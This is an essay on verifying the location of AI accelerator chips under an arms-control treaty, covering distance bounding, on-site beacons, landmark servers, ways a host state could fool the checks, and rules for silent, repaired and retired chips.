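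The timed part is then simple enough for a few logic gates to do. In the simple radio tags Hancke and Kuhn had in mind, the cryptography could take several milliseconds, while the timed reply could vary by only tens of nanoseconds.

A relay has a better chance against this protocol because it can guess the beacon's next challenge and ask the chip for that answer early. It guesses the challenge correctly half the time. When it guesses wrong, it can no longer get the right answer from the chip and has to guess the reply, which works half the time. Its overall chance is three in four per round, or about 1 in 100 million over 64 rounds and 1 in 10 quadrillion over 128. At 3.3 microseconds each, 128 rounds would take less than half a millisecond.

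Neither protocol works if a small helper device near the beacon has the chip's secret bits. In a data center, the obvious source of a leak is the host computer. If its software can read the two lists, the owner can copy them to the helper and move the GPU anywhere. Both lists must therefore stay inside the GPU, in memory that the owner can't read.

### What current chips could do

Nobody appears to have published a distance-bounding test on an AI accelerator. The closest experiment used an ordinary Intel processor. In *ProximiTEE* (2018), Dhar, Puddu and colleagues plugged a small trusted device into a server's USB port to check that the server was answering the device's questions itself, not passing them to another machine. The answers came from an enclave, a protected area of the processor that the operating system can't read. The device first checked the enclave's attestation and agreed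 on an encryption key with it. The device then sent random numbers, and the enclave added one to each and returned the result.

Puddu's doctoral thesis gives an average round-trip time of 185 microseconds. When a second computer answered through a one-meter cable, the average rose to 264 microseconds, even though the researchers had prepared its answers in advance so it could reply instantly. The device accepts the server if at least 15 of 50 replies arrive within 186 microseconds. Puddu calculates that this rule would reject an honest server only about once in 43 million attempts and that a relay would have practically no chance of passing.

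After that, the device keeps checking. Puddu estimates a 1.6 in 10,000 chance that it will wrongly cut off an honest server over ten years. At that rate, 100,000 devices would produce about 16 false alarms in a decade, whereas internet checks with a 5 percent error rate would produce 5,000 in a single round. Servers full of busy GPUs may be less consistent than the test machine, but the false alarm rate could rise a lot and still be far below that of internet checks.

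The relay result is less reassuring for a treaty. A signal crosses a meter of cable and back in about 10 nanoseconds, so nearly all of the extra 79 microseconds came from the software that forwarded the messages. Puddu assumed an attacker with no physical access to the server, but a host state has that access and could tap the USB connection to forward the messages in hardware. A 5-kilometer relay might then add little more than 33 microseconds, which the experiment didn't test. The 185 microseconds are also far too long for a strict distance limit, because a verifier that counted them all as travel time would have to set the limit at about 28 kilometers.

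The approach should still carry over to GPUs. The computer scientist Bryan Parno had earlier considered distance bounding for the security modules in ordinary computers, but concluded that their signatures were too slow to tell a local reply from a relayed one. Puddu explains that the Intel enclave succeeded because it can be programmed to agree on a key in advance and then use very simple operations. Nvidia's H100 already has dedicated hardware for encrypting its traffic with the host computer, according to O'Gara and colleagues. The H100 could plausibly do the same as the enclave.

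New firmware may therefore be enough for the 5-kilometer test. The GPU would need a hidden temporary key, as in Rajaraman and colleagues' protocol, and would have to answer short challenges ahead of all other work, because waiting for a training step to finish would make the response time vary by milliseconds.

Many data-center network cards can already record when messages arrive and leave to within nanoseconds. Such a card could probably run a distance-bounding protocol sooner than a GPU could, but this would only locate the card, which a technician can unplug. The card would be more useful as a fast route to the GPU. Nvidia's GPUDirect lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU, and a beacon's challenge could take the same path.

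A strict 500-meter limit would almost certainly need extra hardware, such as a small circuit attached to the accelerator that stores the two lists and looks up the answers. The secure processor that Scher and Thiergart describe could contain this circuit. Adding the circuit to a chip already in a data center would require temporary physical access, which inspectors could arrange for the same visit when they install the beacons.

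### Wired servers, radio, tags and satellite antennas

In its 2024 proposal, IAPS set aside short-range devices such as contactless tags because someone would have to install equipment next to the chips in every data center. It made an exception if "there is already an agreement to use such systems universally" and the devices have more secure attestation. A treaty could be that agreement and also cover other kinds of beacon.

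| Beacon | Range | Precision | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired timing server | A whole campus | Under a meter for the timestamps, but the chip's response time usually sets the limit | A locked server on the chips' network, plus new GPU firmware |
| Ultra-wideband radio | Tens of meters indoors, less through racks | About 30 cm or better | A radio fixed to every accelerator and several beacons per hall |
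| Short-range tags | 1 cm to 100 m | Whatever the reading range is, provided nobody relays the signal | A tag fixed to every accelerator and readers in or near the racks |
| Roof antenna for authenticated satellite signals | Anywhere with a clear view of the sky | Several meters, for the antenna only | An antenna, a protected cable and a secure clock |

A wired timing server is the best place to start because it uses the chips' existing network, and one server could check thousands of chips. Hancke and Kuhn warn that software only sees a message after many layers of processing have blurred its arrival time, so the network card has to do the timing. Each challenge might as well contain a whole random number instead of a single bit, because even the smallest standard message lasts only about 5 nanoseconds at 100 gigabits per second.

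One server can't enforce a strict 500-meter limit across a large campus. A square site 2 kilometers on a side would need up to nine servers, or one in each building.

Ultra-wideband radio sends very short pulses over a wide band of frequencies. Hancke and Kuhn estimate a radio's distance resolution by dividing the speed of light by its bandwidth. By this estimate, a radio with a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz has a resolution of 30 centimeters, while an ordinary contactless card, with about 300 kilohertz, has a resolution of a kilometer.

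The radio also has to answer quickly. Rasmussen and Čapkun, in *Realization of RF Distance Bounding*, report that converting and interpreting a radio signal normally adds about 170 nanoseconds. They avoided this delay with a device that reflects the challenge straight back on one of two channels without interpreting it first. The choice of channel carries the device's secret bit. The device replied in under a nanosecond, so a cheating device could appear at most about 15 centimeters closer than it was.

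A treaty wouldn't need anything so fast. A delay of 170 nanoseconds corresponds to 25 meters, which is precise enough to tell most buildings apart. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) cites an earlier device that took about 100 nanoseconds, or 15 meters. Telling one hall from the next would require a faster design. The metal in GPU racks is a larger practical problem because it blocks and reflects radio signals.

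Short-range tags are cheap and simple but give much weaker evidence. Contactless cards normally work at distances between 10 centimeters and a meter. A host can get around this limit by placing one transponder near the reader and another near the tag, and relaying signals between them. The tag's timing can't expose the relay unless the chip is more than about a kilometer away. Even without a relay, a tag only shows its own location, so it would have to be designed to break if anyone removed it from the accelerator.

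Measuring signal strength wouldn't help, because a host can transmit with more power. Ultrasound travels so slowly that a device can take microseconds to reply, but a host could carry the signal most of the way by radio, which is about a million times faster.

A roof antenna can't locate a chip inside the building at all. It can help to confirm where the beacon is.

### Chips that check each other

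The beacon doesn't have to time every chip directly if the machines also check on one another. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of Caspia Technologies, describes a system in which machines regularly contact their neighbors. If someone removes one machine, the others detect that it is missing. To avoid detection, a smuggler would have to move the whole group. Tehranipoor says the method shows that the machines are together but not where they are.

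This is a serious gap under a treaty, because a host state could easily move a whole group of neighboring chips together. A single beacon, a device at a known position, would close it. If one chip is within 50 meters of the beacon and a second chip is within 20 meters of the first, the second must be within 70 meters of the beacon. The limits add up along a chain, so ten links of 100 meters each would prove only that the last chip was within a kilometer of the beacon.

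Short chains would work well in modern AI racks. Nvidia's NVL72 design connects 72 GPUs in one rack with copper cables at most a few meters long. If those GPUs could time each other over the cables, a beacon would need to check only one GPU in each rack. A hall with 10,000 chips would then need about 139 checks instead of 10,000.

However, a cable between two machines doesn't prove that they are close. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) describes a "cuckoo" attack, in which malicious software on the connected machine secretly forwards every request to a machine elsewhere that the attacker controls. The second machine's security hardware is genuine and can't detect that it is answering for another machine. The GPUs in a rack would therefore need to run a timed protocol with each other to show that they are close.

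De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also propose that the verifier could use a device whose identity it has already confirmed to help identify others. One corrupted chip could then make it appear that dozens of chips were still in the building after they had left. To reduce this risk, the verifier should pick a different GPU at random for each check and require confirmation of each chip from several neighbors.

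*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a related method that works inside a single machine. It combines evidence from a protected program with evidence from the server's security module to prove that the program is running in the same chassis as the module. This could stop a host computer from answering on behalf of a program running elsewhere. A treaty check would need similar evidence that the GPU is in that chassis.

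### Proving where the beacon is

Every distance limit from a beacon depends on the beacon being where the verifier thinks it is. Puddu suggests that a cloud company could plug a device into a server in a particular data center and tell customers its public key, but the customers would have to trust the company about the device's location. A treaty verifier can't trust the host, so inspectors would have to install the beacon themselves, measure its position and bolt it to the building.

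Inspectors would then have to protect the beacon between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its surveillance cameras in tamper-indicating housings, as Avellar and Grunewald note, and a beacon could have a similar case. But inspectors wouldn't discover a broken seal until they returned, which might be months later. A beacon should therefore erase its secret key as soon as anyone opens the case or unbolts it from the wall. It would then stop giving valid answers, and the verifier would know to send someone.

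Landmark servers outside the fence can time the beacon as a second check. This avoids the main problem with timing GPUs from outside, because the verifier helped design the beacon and knows exactly how fast it can reply. With four landmarks a kilometer away on straight fiber, the timing shows that the beacon is within about 620 meters of its declared position. A chip within 500 meters of the beacon is then within about 1.1 kilometers of that position. That is precise enough for a large rural campus, but in a dense cluster like Ashburn, the verifier would depend mainly on the bolts and seals.

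The outside timing can also reveal smaller changes. An extra meter of fiber adds 10 nanoseconds to the round trip, so a sudden change in timing could prompt a visit even if it didn't prove that anyone had moved the beacon.

Satellite signals offer another check. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using the Satellite Time and Location service and Galileo, the European positioning system, which offers authenticated signals. Galileo might be more acceptable in a treaty between the United States and China than either country's own system. IAPS also suggests using authenticated Galileo signals to improve precision at data centers near borders.

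Authentication stops a host from inventing signals, but not from forwarding real ones. The host could leave the antenna on the roof of the declared facility and send its signals to a beacon 5 kilometers away. The signals would all arrive late by the same amount, at least 17 microseconds, so the receiver would still calculate the position of the antenna, and the only visible error would be in the time.

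O'Gara and colleagues recommend a secure clock for this reason, but it would have to keep time accurately. A clock that drifts by one part in a billion is off by 86 microseconds after a day, so if the beacon lost the satellite signals for five hours, the drift could hide the delay. A small atomic clock would drift much less.

### Espionage, isolated networks and foreign devices

A state may not want a rival's equipment inside its most valuable data centers. The rival might use a beacon to secretly record what the chips are doing or steal a model, and hackers might use it to break in.

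Baker and colleagues discuss how to limit these risks for more intrusive equipment, including network taps that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers. The host could physically restrict what the equipment transmits and how much. It could put the equipment inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and check people for storage devices as they leave. Someone might still bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues point out that companies already accept that risk in their own data centers.

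These measures should work better for a beacon, which sends very little data. A record of one chip's identity and round-trip time might take 100 bytes. Hourly records for 10,000 chips would total one megabyte an hour, or about 2.2 kilobits per second. If the host capped the connection at that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 114 years.

A cap on how much data a beacon can send wouldn't stop it from leaking something small, such as a password. The host should therefore be able to read every report before it leaves the building. The beacon would sign its reports so the host couldn't change them undetected, but some kinds of signature contain random numbers that could hide a message. The parties could avoid this by choosing a kind that allows only one valid signature for each report.

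Some data centers have no internet connection, for security reasons. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how a location check could work there. A beacon is the natural solution, because it can generate its own challenges and time the replies entirely within the building, so the chips' network would need no outside connection. The beacon could send its reports through a one-way link, which physically can't carry anything in.

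Outside landmarks need a two-way connection to a beacon to confirm its position, so they cannot do this for a beacon that has only a one-way link. The parties could bolt a second beacon to the first, with no data connection between them, and have the landmarks locate the second one. Otherwise, they would have to rely on seals and satellite signals to confirm the first beacon's position. Inspectors could also collect the reports in person, but the verifier might then learn about missing chips months too late.

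Distrust of foreign hardware is harder to overcome. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met Nvidia over "serious security issues" with its H20 chips. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be disabled remotely.

The complaint was about hidden functions in a product that China had bought from an American company. A treaty beacon would be a separate device that both governments had agreed to, and Chinese inspectors could install the same equipment in American data centers. It could also be simple enough to examine thoroughly. The software on the USB device that Puddu describes has only about 3,800 lines of code, most of them in a standard encryption library. The two sides could build a batch of beacons together, then pick some at random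 to install and others to take apart.

Tao Burga, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, told Semiconductor Engineering that location verification doesn't really give attackers a new way in, but a remote shutdown feature could. A treaty that kept the two separate would address the more alarming part of China's complaint, which is about remote shutdown.

These answers work for the beacon but not for new GPU firmware. China would still have to install Nvidia firmware on chips in its most sensitive facilities and trust it to do nothing except respond to challenges. American inspectors would likewise have to trust Huawei's firmware, which might give false responses to help the Chinese government. This is a strong argument for the separate secure processor that Scher and Thiergart propose, since both sides could examine it and neither chipmaker would control it.

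Other countries in the treaty would also need reason to trust the results. Hancke and Kuhn say that their protocol proves nothing to a third party who doesn't trust the verifier. The beacon and the chip share a key, so whoever controls the beacon could invent the chip's replies, either to accuse the host of cheating or to cover up for an ally. If the chip signed a record of each exchange, the signature would show that the chip took part, but the times would still come from the beacon. A host that feared a false accusation could ask for a second beacon under a neutral country's control and compare the two sets of readings.

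## How a host state could make the check pass falsely

A distance limit depends on three assumptions: the named chip produced the reply, the signal traveled no faster than the verifier assumed, and the landmark's clock and position are right. A host state that wants a hidden chip to pass the check has to make at least one of them false.

Researchers designed few delay-based methods to withstand a host state. IAPS noted in its 2024 proposal that most schemes assume the cheater is a cloud company moving customers' data abroad to save money. The proposal put the harder treaty cases in its most demanding class, in which the attacker spends heavily and doesn't care about being caught. A host state may not fit that class exactly, because a state that didn't care about being caught could leave the treaty. A state that stays in and cheats has the same resources but wants to remain hidden, so even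 an imperfect check may deter it.

### Late replies

Any host can make a chip answer late. Suppose one landmark is 100 kilometers west of a chip and another is 100 kilometers east. With straight fiber and the vacuum rule, each landmark's limit is 150 kilometers. Along the line between the landmarks, the two limits together allow any position from 50 kilometers west to 50 kilometers east of the chip's true position.

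Now the host delays only the replies to the western landmark, until that limit grows to 250 kilometers. The chip could then be anywhere from 50 kilometers west to 150 kilometers east. Its true position is still within the range, because adding delay can only enlarge a circle. But the middle of the range, which some methods report as the chip's location, has moved 50 kilometers east. If the host had falsely declared that the chip was at a site there, the location estimate would match the declaration.

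A strict maximum delay would expose the hidden chip. An honest chip at the declared site would be 50 kilometers from the eastern landmark and could reply over straight fiber in 0.5 milliseconds, so the verifier can reject any slower reply. The hidden chip is 100 kilometers from the same landmark, and even light in a vacuum would need 0.67 milliseconds for the round trip. IAPS recommends such a hard limit.

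Gill, Ganjali and colleagues (2010) measured how far selective delays could shift a location estimate in *Dude, where's that IP?*. They simulated 2,500 attempts using measurements from 50 PlanetLab computers. The method under attack drew a calibrated circle around each landmark and reported the center of the overlap, and all the landmarks were honest. IAPS summarizes the result as shifts of up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. The 74 percent applies only to attempted moves of less than 1,000 kilometers, and the figure for moves of all lengths was 36 percent. A cheat could also achieve shifts of more than 1,000 kilometers.

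Those detection rates depend on a very generous rule. The simulated verifier rejected a result only if the overlap covered more than a million square kilometers, about the size of Texas and California combined, while a campus like Abilene covers about four square kilometers.

The cheats also had little control over where they appeared to be. For moves within North America, the reported position missed the intended one by a median of 1,143 kilometers. Cheats who knew the verifier's calibration missed by 671 kilometers, but they had to add more delay, and the verifier rejected 83 percent of their attempts. When the intended position was outside North America, where there were no landmarks, the smallest miss was 4,947 kilometers. Adding delay can't make a distant machine appear to be in the middle of a group of landmarks, so Gill and colleagues advise putting landmarks in the region where a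 cheat would want to appear, which for a treaty is the declared facility.

Some location methods also map the routers that a message passes through. Gill and colleagues found these easier to fool, because the operator of a large network can misrepresent its own routers. A treaty verifier should therefore be wary of using network data from the host to improve its precision.

Abdou and van Oorschot cite a more accurate attack, which combined longer and shorter delays to put a false position within a few tens of kilometers of the intended one. Shortening the delays was possible because the attack targeted ordinary network test messages, whose timing is unprotected. Requiring a signed reply to an unpredictable challenge prevents this, as long as the signing key is secret.

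### Faster connections

The host can't send a signal faster than light, but it can easily send one faster than the internet usually does, which undermines calibration. IAPS found that academic researchers generally assume, often without saying so, that cheats won't do this, and that nobody had published calculations of how much cheats could gain by it.

Private fiber is cheap for a state. IAPS estimated that leasing one strand from Kaliningrad, Russia, to Gdansk, Poland, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, and many states already have their own lines.

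A fast connection can be harder to notice than added delay, because late replies leave a suspiciously large area in which the chip could be. Fast replies leave a small area, so the verifier may become more confident in a wrong answer. IAPS thinks fast replies would also tend to shift the estimated location toward the side with the most landmarks.

Signals in private fiber can't travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a verifier that no longer trusts its calibration can use that speed to calculate the chip's maximum distance and accept a larger circle of possible locations. For a round trip of 30 milliseconds, the maximum is 4,500 kilometers, about three times the greatest distance in the data from Sheng and colleagues.

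A host that speeds up the chip's reply can likewise hide extra distance if the verifier has subtracted too much response time.

### Copied keys

The chip's secret key is the central weakness, because the verifier has no other proof of which machine is replying. If the host copied the key, a small device at the declared facility could answer while the real chip ran somewhere else. The reply would pass whether it was timed from a landmark 50 kilometers away or from a beacon in the same hall. More precise timing would only locate the small device more accurately.

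Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks. They say it is unclear how well chips such as the H100 protect their keys, but think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states. Tee and Happel, citing Nvidia's own documentation, write that the company's security features aren't designed to withstand advanced attackers with physical access. A host state has that access, and may have had it for years before the first inspector arrives.

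Each chip has its own key, so hiding 10,000 chips this way would mean copying 10,000 keys. That might be slow and expensive, and could damage some chips. But a state with influence over the manufacturer might not need to touch the chips. If the manufacturer kept a record of the keys, or could issue valid certificates for new ones, the state could supply stand-ins for any number of chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that states may try to weaken the security of chips during production. Treaty negotiators would have to take this risk seriously for American chips in the United States and Chinese chips in China.

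According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the smugglers used stand-ins, showing inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers. A device with a copied key would be the electronic equivalent, and the host could use both together.

One defense, used by Abdou and van Oorschot, is to attach a small puzzle to each timed message, so that a single machine answering for many others falls behind. This would make it harder for one cheap device to impersonate a whole hall of chips. The puzzles have to be very easy, though, because solving them adds to the response time and the verifier can't safely subtract that addition. A state could also afford a separate device for each chip.

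Better protection for the key would solve more of the problem. Scher and Thiergart expect new chips with stronger security to take at least two years, including the testing needed for both sides to trust them. Their separate secure processor could protect existing chips sooner, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Ansari says location checks built into hardware with strong tamper resistance still need research and development. Key protection, which a treaty depends on most, is therefore the least ready part of the check. Installing fresh keys in front of inspectors would help only if the chips could protect them afterward.

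### Hardware fingerprints

Tee and Happel's fingerprint test, which would replace the stored key, makes a GPU's many processing units all try to add one to a shared counter at once. The order in which they reach it differs slightly between GPUs, and that pattern is the GPU's fingerprint.

The verifier would record fingerprints for each GPU before its sale. To check the GPU later, the verifier would send it a seed, a number that changes which units race and how long they wait, and compare the resulting fingerprint with the recorded one. Each check needs a new seed, or the host could save an old answer and send it again.

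Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, running each one ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of the two runs raised this to 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100 percent), which is the basis for their claim of "up to 100%" accuracy.

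This result is promising, but the test was small. Picking the right GPU out of 24 is much easier than picking it out of 100,000, some of which may have very similar fingerprints. Even at the same 1.2 percent error rate, each round of single-run checks on 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,200 wrong identifications. Tee and Happel also don't know whether a fingerprint stays the same after someone moves the GPU, turns it off and on, or runs it at a different temperature.

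The most important unknown is whether a cheating host could produce the fingerprint without the GPU. None of the 24 GPUs in the test was set up to cheat, and nobody tried to simulate one. Tee and Happel say that establishing security would probably take several rounds of attacks and improvements. They suggest developing many different fingerprint tests so that a host couldn't prepare for all of them.

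Recording enough fingerprints would also take time. Daily checks over five years would use about 1,825 seeds. With eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each seed, every GPU would need about 12 hours of recording. Hourly checks would increase that to about 12 days. The verifier would have to keep the records secret from the host, because anyone who had them could answer the checks without the GPU.

The test is too slow to give a precise distance limit, so it may be best used occasionally, while inspectors are beside the rack, to check that the GPU there is the one in the registry.

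### Corrupted landmarks

A landmark is an ordinary server, and a host that takes control of it can make it report any delay. IAPS reports that *ReliableBox* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone who manipulated a third of the landmarks could shift a position by about 700 kilometers. The paper's system checks whether a cloud company keeps backup copies of data where it promised to. It calculates a position from the distances to several landmarks, so the 700 kilometers is a shift in a location estimate, like the figures from Gill and colleagues.

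The host can only lengthen the time that an honest landmark measures. A corrupted landmark can also report a time that is too short, which is more dangerous because it makes a distant chip look close. Sheng and colleagues use each landmark's reading to limit how far the chip could be from the declared site in every direction. To allow for k corrupted landmarks, they discard the k tightest limits in each direction and use the next tightest.

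The same method works for a ring of six evenly spaced landmarks around a treaty facility. The table assumes straight fiber, the vacuum rule, an exactly known response time, and a host that corrupts whichever landmarks help it most.

| Corrupted landmarks, out of six | Farthest the chip could be from the facility | With landmarks 1 km away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55L | 0.55 km |
| 1 | 0.72L | 0.72 km |
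| 2 | 1.12L | 1.1 km |
| 3 | 1.72L | 1.7 km |
| 4 | 2.28L | 2.3 km |
| 5 | 2.5L | 2.5 km |
| 6 | No limit | No limit |

A single honest landmark is enough to keep the chip within 2.5 kilometers, so the host gains little unless it corrupts all six landmarks in the ring. Sheng and colleagues assume that the corrupted landmarks are scattered at random and make up less than a set share of the total. Neither assumption is safe when one state's security service can reach every server. Six identical servers would also share the same software flaws, so one attack might work on all of them. Using different hardware and software for each would make it more likely that at least one stays honest.

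An error in a landmark's clock or recorded position does less damage. The landmark only times round trips, so its clock doesn't need to agree with any other clock. If it measures a round trip as 1 microsecond too short, the distance limit is 150 meters too short. If the landmark is 500 meters from its recorded position, its circle is off by the same distance. Landmarks can catch larger errors by timing one another and checking for impossibly fast replies. Sheng and colleagues use a similar test during calibration and discard the pairs whose claimed distance is largest for their delay.

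### Landmarks on the host's soil

The landmarks for a campus like Abilene have to be just outside the fence, deep inside the country under inspection. IAPS notes that landmarks in China would be within reach of the Chinese military. Moving them abroad would make them much safer but far less useful. The nearest part of Mexico is about 350 kilometers from Abilene. Even with straight fiber, a landmark there could at best place the chips within a 525-kilometer radius, which would include Austin and San Antonio.

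Foreign landmarks can still reveal that chips are far from their declared facility. Weinberg and Cho used delay measurements to check the locations of proxy servers, which relay internet traffic for other people. A third of the servers were definitely not in the countries their operators advertised, and another third might not have been. Under a treaty, a foreign measurement that ruled out the declared facility would show that something was wrong, even if every landmark near the facility gave a perfect result. But if the host moved chips 50 kilometers and corrupted the whole local ring, the foreign landmark in Mexico probably wouldn't detect the move.

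An embassy could be a useful compromise as a landmark site, since the host has no legal right to enter it. The Chinese embassy in Washington is about 40 kilometers from Ashburn, so a landmark there could use a distance limit of about 60 kilometers. That is too coarse to identify a building, but much more precise than anything China could measure from outside the United States. However, most rural campuses have no embassy or consulate nearby.

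For the precise check, the verifier has to protect equipment that it can't watch constantly. Landmarks could have the same self-erasing cases as facility beacons. A case wouldn't detect someone breaking in over the network, so the landmarks should also run as little software as possible and accept only remote changes that both parties have approved.

Under joint ownership, each state could keep its own server in the same hut, time the same chips and compare the results. Like a second beacon, the host's server would protect the host against a false accusation. It wouldn't reassure the verifier, which can trust only equipment that the host hasn't altered, and both servers would still accept a copied key.

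The table lists what a verifier could still conclude if each assumption failed on its own.

| Assumption | Possible sign of failure | Resolution left |
|---|---|---|
| The host isn't delaying replies selectively (needed only for location estimates) | A large overlap, or replies slower than the maximum | The distance limit stays valid but becomes larger |
| The connection is no faster than those used for calibration | A sudden fall in delay, or none | The vacuum limit, three times as large in the 30-millisecond example |
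| The signal travels no faster than light in fiber | A sudden fall in delay, or none | The vacuum limit, 1.5 times as large |
| The chip can't reply faster than the verifier assumed | Replies faster than the expected minimum, or none | 150 m coarser for each microsecond of error |
| Only the named chip has its key | A fingerprint that doesn't match, or a stand-in found by inspectors | None |
| The landmark's clock is right | Disagreement with a second clock | 150 m coarser for each microsecond missed |
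| The landmark is where the verifier thinks it is | Impossible delays between landmarks | Coarser by the size of the position error |
| No more than two of six nearby landmarks are corrupted | Opened cases, or readings that conflict | Up to 2.5 km with landmarks 1 km away, if at least one is honest |
| At least one nearby landmark is honest | A foreign reading that excludes the facility, or none | About 60 km from an embassy near Ashburn; hundreds of km from abroad for Abilene |

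## Covering silent chips and adding physical checks

Even with honest landmarks and secure keys, a delay check locates only registered chips that reply. A silent chip could be in a crate, on a truck, on a repair bench or running in a hidden data center, and the verifier couldn't tell which. A treaty therefore needs a rule for every legitimate reason a chip might be silent, or the host state can use any of those reasons as an excuse.

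### Rules for chips that can't reply

Stored chips are the easiest to cover because nobody needs to touch them. Inspectors can count them, seal the crates and return later to check the seals. Baker would also have inspectors confirm that a storage site isn't secretly operating as a data center. Its power supply is a good clue, since 10,000 H100s can draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is far more than an ordinary warehouse needs.

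The delay check can time a chip's move between sites, from its last reply at the old site to its first reply at the new one. If the drive takes 8 hours and installation takes a day, but the first reply comes after four days, more than two days are unaccounted for. Baker suggests video surveillance throughout the journey, with GPS and security for the vehicles. A sealed container and a deadline for the first reply would be cheaper and wouldn't depend on satellite signals, which a host could fake.

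An outage can stop every chip in a building from responding, which could hide the removal of a few racks. The host should have to report any outage within an hour, and every chip should have to respond again when the connection returns. If only the outside link fails, a beacon inside the facility can keep timing the chips, store the readings, and send them later. A power cut stops the chips too, but cameras can keep recording. The IAEA uses cameras with batteries that last for long periods without outside power. For data centers that are permanently offline, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits.

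A reply schedule cannot cover unregistered chips. Baker proposes monitoring production machines and exits at chip plants, counting the chips in declared server rooms, and comparing buildings with their plans to find secret rooms. Satellites and short-notice inspections would cover other places. The treaty should treat any unregistered chip as a violation once the initial registration period ends. Otherwise, a host could always say it was about to register the chips that inspectors had just found.

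### Repairs and retirements

Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of the GPUs a year. They argue from this that removing a few more chips for inspection would be little trouble for owners. Repairs could also give a cheating state cover for removing chips, since at that rate technicians would legitimately remove about 450 of every 100,000 chips a year.

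That total would vary by chance even if everyone were honest. For an average of 450, the standard deviation is about 21, the square root of 450. A state that passed off 16 working chips as broken would raise the total to 466, which wouldn't look unusual. The 0.45 percent rate is also uncertain, because it amounts to fewer than five of 1,056 GPUs a year. A host could plausibly claim twice the rate and divert another 450 chips.

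Examining every removal would be better than looking for a suspicious total. If the 100,000 chips were in 20 buildings, each building would average one removal about every 16 days. The host could keep each failed chip in a sealed box until an inspector had matched it to the registry. A chip that has really failed may be unable to sign anything, so the inspector would have to examine the hardware or watch someone destroy it.

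The rule should also prevent working chips from leaving with broken ones. An H100 server usually holds eight GPUs. If technicians sent away the whole server each time a chip failed, 3,600 chips a year would leave the building, and 3,150 of them would still work.

If owners replaced their chips every five years, they would retire 20,000 of the 100,000 each year, about 44 times the number of repairs. Baker suggests having inspectors and unattended cameras monitor the destruction of old chips. Alternatively, the treaty could require owners to store the chips first, until they were obsolete or unusable.

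### How often a chip should answer

Suppose the host has a hidden site an hour's drive away. Technicians need an hour to unplug and load a server, an hour to drive it there, and an hour to install and start it. The return takes as long, so the chip is idle for six hours each round trip. If checks come at fixed times, the host can remove the chip just after one check and return it in time for the next. Checks every 24 hours would leave 18 hours to use the chip at the hidden site, while checks every 6 hours would leave none.

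A developer can save a training run and resume it later, so a state could spread one over many trips. The table shows this for 16 H100s, which would need 7.3 days to complete a run large enough to require approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If checks come at random times, the host's best plan is a single absence of about 181 hours, because extra trips would only add travel time. If the checks are also independent and T is the average gap between them in hours, the chance that none falls within an absence of A hours is e^(−A/T).

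| Average gap between checks | Fixed times: how long the secret run would take | Random times: chance of completing it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Impossible | Practically zero |
| 12 hours | 15 days | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 24 hours | 10 days | 1 in 1,900 |
| 7 days | 8 days | 1 in 3 |

If checks happen at fixed times, a host can always escape detection by fitting trips between them, unless the gaps are too short to be useful. Random checks are much more likely to catch long absences than short ones. With an average gap of six hours, they would miss an eight-hour trip about a quarter of the time, whereas fixed checks every six hours would always catch it.

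The treaty could combine them by checking at random about once an hour, with never more than six hours between checks. If a closer hidden site cut the six lost hours to three, a five-hour trip would still have only about a 1 in 150 chance of avoiding a check. The timing has to be unpredictable. Making one check at a random moment in each six-hour block would be a mistake, because a host checked in the first minute of a block would know it had nearly six hours free.

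Checking each chip at its own random times also helps. If the 16 chips were all checked together once a week on average, they would have a 1 in 3 chance of escaping. With separate weekly checks, the chance that all 16 escaped would be about 1 in 31 million.

These figures assume that someone acts on a missed reply. If the host can blame a network fault for two days before inspectors arrive, a chip can be missing for those two days however often the verifier checks it. The verifier should retry within minutes, since a reboot or brief network problem will soon pass but an absent chip will still not reply.

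The temporary key for fast replies could also show the verifier that a chip had lost power, even if the chip hadn't missed a check. If the GPU keeps the key only in memory that needs power, unplugging the chip erases it, and the chip has to agree on a new one when it restarts. Restarts are common, so one would prove little, but two servers restarting together without a maintenance record would justify a visit. A host could try to keep the servers running on batteries in the truck, which would be awkward but possible.

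### Seals, cameras and laser curtains

Seals suit equipment that people rarely open. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers. Baker reports that IAEA inspectors verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. Sealing every server is therefore feasible, though technicians would break the seals when they replace fans and power supplies.

Unlike seals, cameras can record a removal as it happens. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a host might replace a live feed with AI-generated video, so they want each camera to identify itself with a certificate stored in its hardware and to be visible to at least one other camera. They also suggest that auditors direct live video tours and ask staff to do something unscripted, such as hold up a code. For routine surveillance, the cameras could face doors and loading docks to record equipment leaving without filming anyone's screen.

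Nuclear inspectors also use lasers to watch an opening or enclose an area. *Using Laser Scanners as Smart Sensors to Detect and Categorize Entry/Exit Events* (Richir, Dransart and Buchet, 2017) describes two scanners over the door of a plutonium store. They record movements in and out, so the operator can use the store when no inspector is there. Data halls must also stay usable without an inspector present, because technicians go in every day. *Laser Curtain for Containment Testing* (2020) reports a near full-scale test in Argentina of a system that can track specific objects inside a defined area. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using such scanners alongside cameras, because a host would have to fool both at once.

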